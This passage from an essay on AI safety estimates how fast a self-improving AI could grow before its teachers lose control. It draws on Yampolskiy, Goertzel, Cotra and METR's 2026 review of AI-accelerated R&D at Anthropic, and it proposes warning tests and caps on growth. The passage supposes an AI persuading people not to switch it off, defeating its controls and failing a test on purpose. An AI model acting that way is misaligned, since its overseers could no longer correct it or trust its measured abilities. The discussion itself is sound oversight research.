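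On this premise, the deadline could come before the system becomes more intelligent than people, since the robot might need only a simple excuse to persuade a teenager not to switch it off. Goertzel told Shapira that even an AI below human level could kill everybody, for example through faulty code connected to a country's weapons. The deadline could also come later, if people have trustworthy AI tools of their own that improve as fast as the system does.

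### Reasons to expect slow growth

How much time the teachers have depends heavily on whether growth speeds up. If the robot must become 1,000 times as capable, on some suitable measure, before it can defeat the family's controls, it needs about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, the teachers have ten years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they have slightly less than two years. In that case, after eighteen months the robot would have doubled its capability only twice and reached 0.4 per cent of the dangerous level, and the teachers would have about six months left.

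AERA's limited computing power and memory are one reason to expect the slower pattern. Another is that experience takes time. AERA and experience-based AI test their knowledge against what happens next, so a robot cannot learn in a week how ten winters affect the back door. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that even a human baby, with hardware well suited to the job, needs decades of education to perform like an adult.

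He also collects theoretical obstacles to recursive self-improvement:

- Physics limits how much computing any machine can do, and some problems leave no room for improvement. Researchers have already solved checkers completely.
- Returns can shrink quickly. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20 per cent faster on the first attempt, 3 per cent on the second, and soon no faster at all.
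- A system may be unable to tell whether a change is an improvement. One version may play better chess and worse poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own.
- A system that understands itself at the start may become too complex to go on doing so.
- Errors that do no immediate harm can build up over many generations until the system fails.

Matt Mahoney proved the most precise of these limits, which concerns a self-improving program's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. This length grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of generations. If each generation writes the next without outside information, anyone could reproduce the millionth from the first program and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits to write. A million generations of rewriting therefore add at most 20 bits of information, apart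 from a fixed overhead.

This bound is less restrictive than it sounds. A program that starts with only the rules of chess can become very strong by playing against itself, because it gains skill through computation and needs almost no new information. The bound also does not cover a robot that learns from its surroundings, as AERA and NARS do.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can turn itself into one that solves a harder problem, he reasons, then it could already solve that problem, with the rewrite as part of the solution. This argument ignores how long the rewrite takes. A robot that must spend a year rewriting itself before it can pick a lock is much less dangerous today than one that can already pick it.

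Teachers can't work out from any of these limits how long they have. Yampolskiy himself thinks today's systems are probably very far below any upper bound, so a system could stop improving and still look superintelligent to us. Accumulated errors might slow the robot down, but they might damage the exit rule first.

### Reasons to expect fast growth

The main argument that growth could be fast is that software gains can compound, because a better designer finds the next improvement sooner. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version, which Yampolskiy reports, this happens only if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. A system that gets better at inventing new methods might meet this condition, but the compiler that stops improving after a few rounds does not.

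Copying a system weakens the argument from experience. A thousand robots that each spend a week in a different house together collect about nineteen years of experience. AERA and experience-based AI store knowledge in small separate pieces, which should make it easier to pool. Copying also spares teachers from repeating a lesson, as Wang noted. But someone still has to check that the lesson works in all thousand houses, and copying the robots doesn't add people to do the checking.

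Goertzel told Shapira that human-level AGI would probably arrive around 2029, give or take a few years, and that a massive increase in its capability would follow within six to twelve months. By rewriting its own software, the system could use its existing hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently. Better chips might bring another factor of a hundred after a further year or two. He predicts six to twelve months rather than a week only because an AGI might hesitate to alter itself, just as he would be careful about upgrading his own brain.

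This forecast fits awkwardly with his confidence in upbringing. He wants people to raise a compassionate AGI by working with it on beneficial projects as it matures. Children mature over nearly two decades, without a hundredfold increase in efficiency in the final year.

The two views are compatible if most of the upbringing happens before the system reaches human level. Goertzel plans to start with OmegaClaw agents, and his forecast leaves about three years for this. The system would then have to retain what it was taught as it becomes superintelligent, and his argument for stable goals does not yet cover the start of that change.

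He also argues that a properly built AGI will choose not to upgrade itself at full speed, which would give its teachers more time. But this assumes that the system has already learned caution about changing itself, so teachers would have to teach that caution early and test it before anything else. Competition could also defeat this approach. Goertzel fears a race in which American and Chinese systems modify themselves as fast as possible to outdo each other, and a cautious system would lose that race.

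Goertzel also favors faster research, which would shorten the time further. When Shapira asked about an imaginary dial that would halve the wait for every research breakthrough, Goertzel said he would speed things up because he expects his group to get there first. The dial might also bring better teaching methods sooner, but it would not speed up a year of shared projects with an AGI.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

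The best current measurements come from Anthropic, which uses AI to build AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

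Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of this on trust.

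Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

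rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments followed its earlier trend, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Her formula also supports the case for slow growth. A household robot that thinks ten times as fast, but still has to try out its ideas in an ordinary house, would learn only about three times as fast. Cotra is more worried about feedback between models and research. If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She treats this as a possibility, since new ideas also get harder to find, which slows research.

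Anthropic has since declared that it has met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold is met when a year's progress equals two years' at the earlier pace and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic can either observe this acceleration or expect it. In a securities filing on 10 November, the company based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

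### A company and a self-modifying machine

These figures describe an organisation that builds a series of models with AI's help, not a single system rewriting itself. Yampolskiy calls improvement "indirect" when people and AI make it together, and "direct" only when a system makes all its own modifications. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

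Anthropic's staff choose what each new model should learn, can test it before release, and can decide not to train the next one. A household robot that learns continuously has no such stopping points unless its designers add them. METR's figures are therefore evidence that AI can speed up AI development, but we cannot infer from them how fast an AERA or a NARS would grow, or whether its goals would drift as it grew.

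People in the loop will not necessarily slow it down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. People may also come to understand less of the process. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work.

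### A warning that comes in time

Anthropic's experience suggests that ordinary measurements detect acceleration late. In October, Anthropic warned in its first filing that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. So in November, even people with access to internal data could not settle whether the July models had crossed it.

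Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that an outsider who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress, while the unreleased models show that the pace itself is rising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that AI capabilities relevant to R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

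A usable warning sign for a growing system would have to appear while people can still act, come from a test the system cannot alter, and trigger a response agreed on beforehand. For the household robot, testers could count how many demonstrations a copy of it needs to learn an unfamiliar task of standard difficulty. Suppose it needs 40 in January, 20 in July and 10 in October. The first halving took six months and the second took three. If each further halving took half as long as the one before, the robot would need only about one demonstration by late December, before the next quarterly test in January. The family would therefore have to freeze the robot's learning in October and repeat the pressure tests on the exit rule before letting it continue.

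That test measures how fast the robot learns, but the deadline for teaching it depends on whether it can keep people from switching it off. Testers should therefore also track the skills it would need to do that, such as persuading a reluctant person or getting through a locked door. They should set the alarm to go off well before the robot can succeed, because a robot that can already prevent a shutdown might have a reason to fail the test on purpose.

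None of the designs appears to measure its own rate of growth. AERA keeps a reliability score for each model, but a robot could double its number of models by learning trivia. NARS records how much evidence it has for each belief, which has the same weakness. Goertzel's basic metagoal comes closest because it tracks a rate of change, but in the system's goals rather than its abilities. In his slides, Steunebrink calls for measuring progress in understanding and proposes repeated pressure tests, but he gives no unit or speed at which teachers should worry. He also says the bounds on a system may be unknown beforehand and may change over time, which makes the lack of a measure more serious.

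AERA's designers could fairly easily add a rough measure of how well the system learns. The executive already creates and rates every model, so it could also record how much experience the system needs after a surprise before it has a reliable model that explains it. A steady fall in that amount across unrelated tasks would suggest that the system was getting better at learning. Because the system cannot rewrite the executive, it could not edit the record directly.

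The same fixed code could hold growth back. Yampolskiy asks whether people could pause self-improvement at any point, and would like a seed system to stop at a set level and wait for instructions. A robot's executive might cap its memory and its number of active models, and raise the caps only after the robot passed its tests at the current level. Teachers would then set the pace of growth instead of having to predict it. But the caps would have to cover whatever drives the growth, since a robot with a fixed number of models can still replace weak ones with better ones. A manufacturer that made its robots wait for their teachers would also have to compete with manufacturers that didn't.
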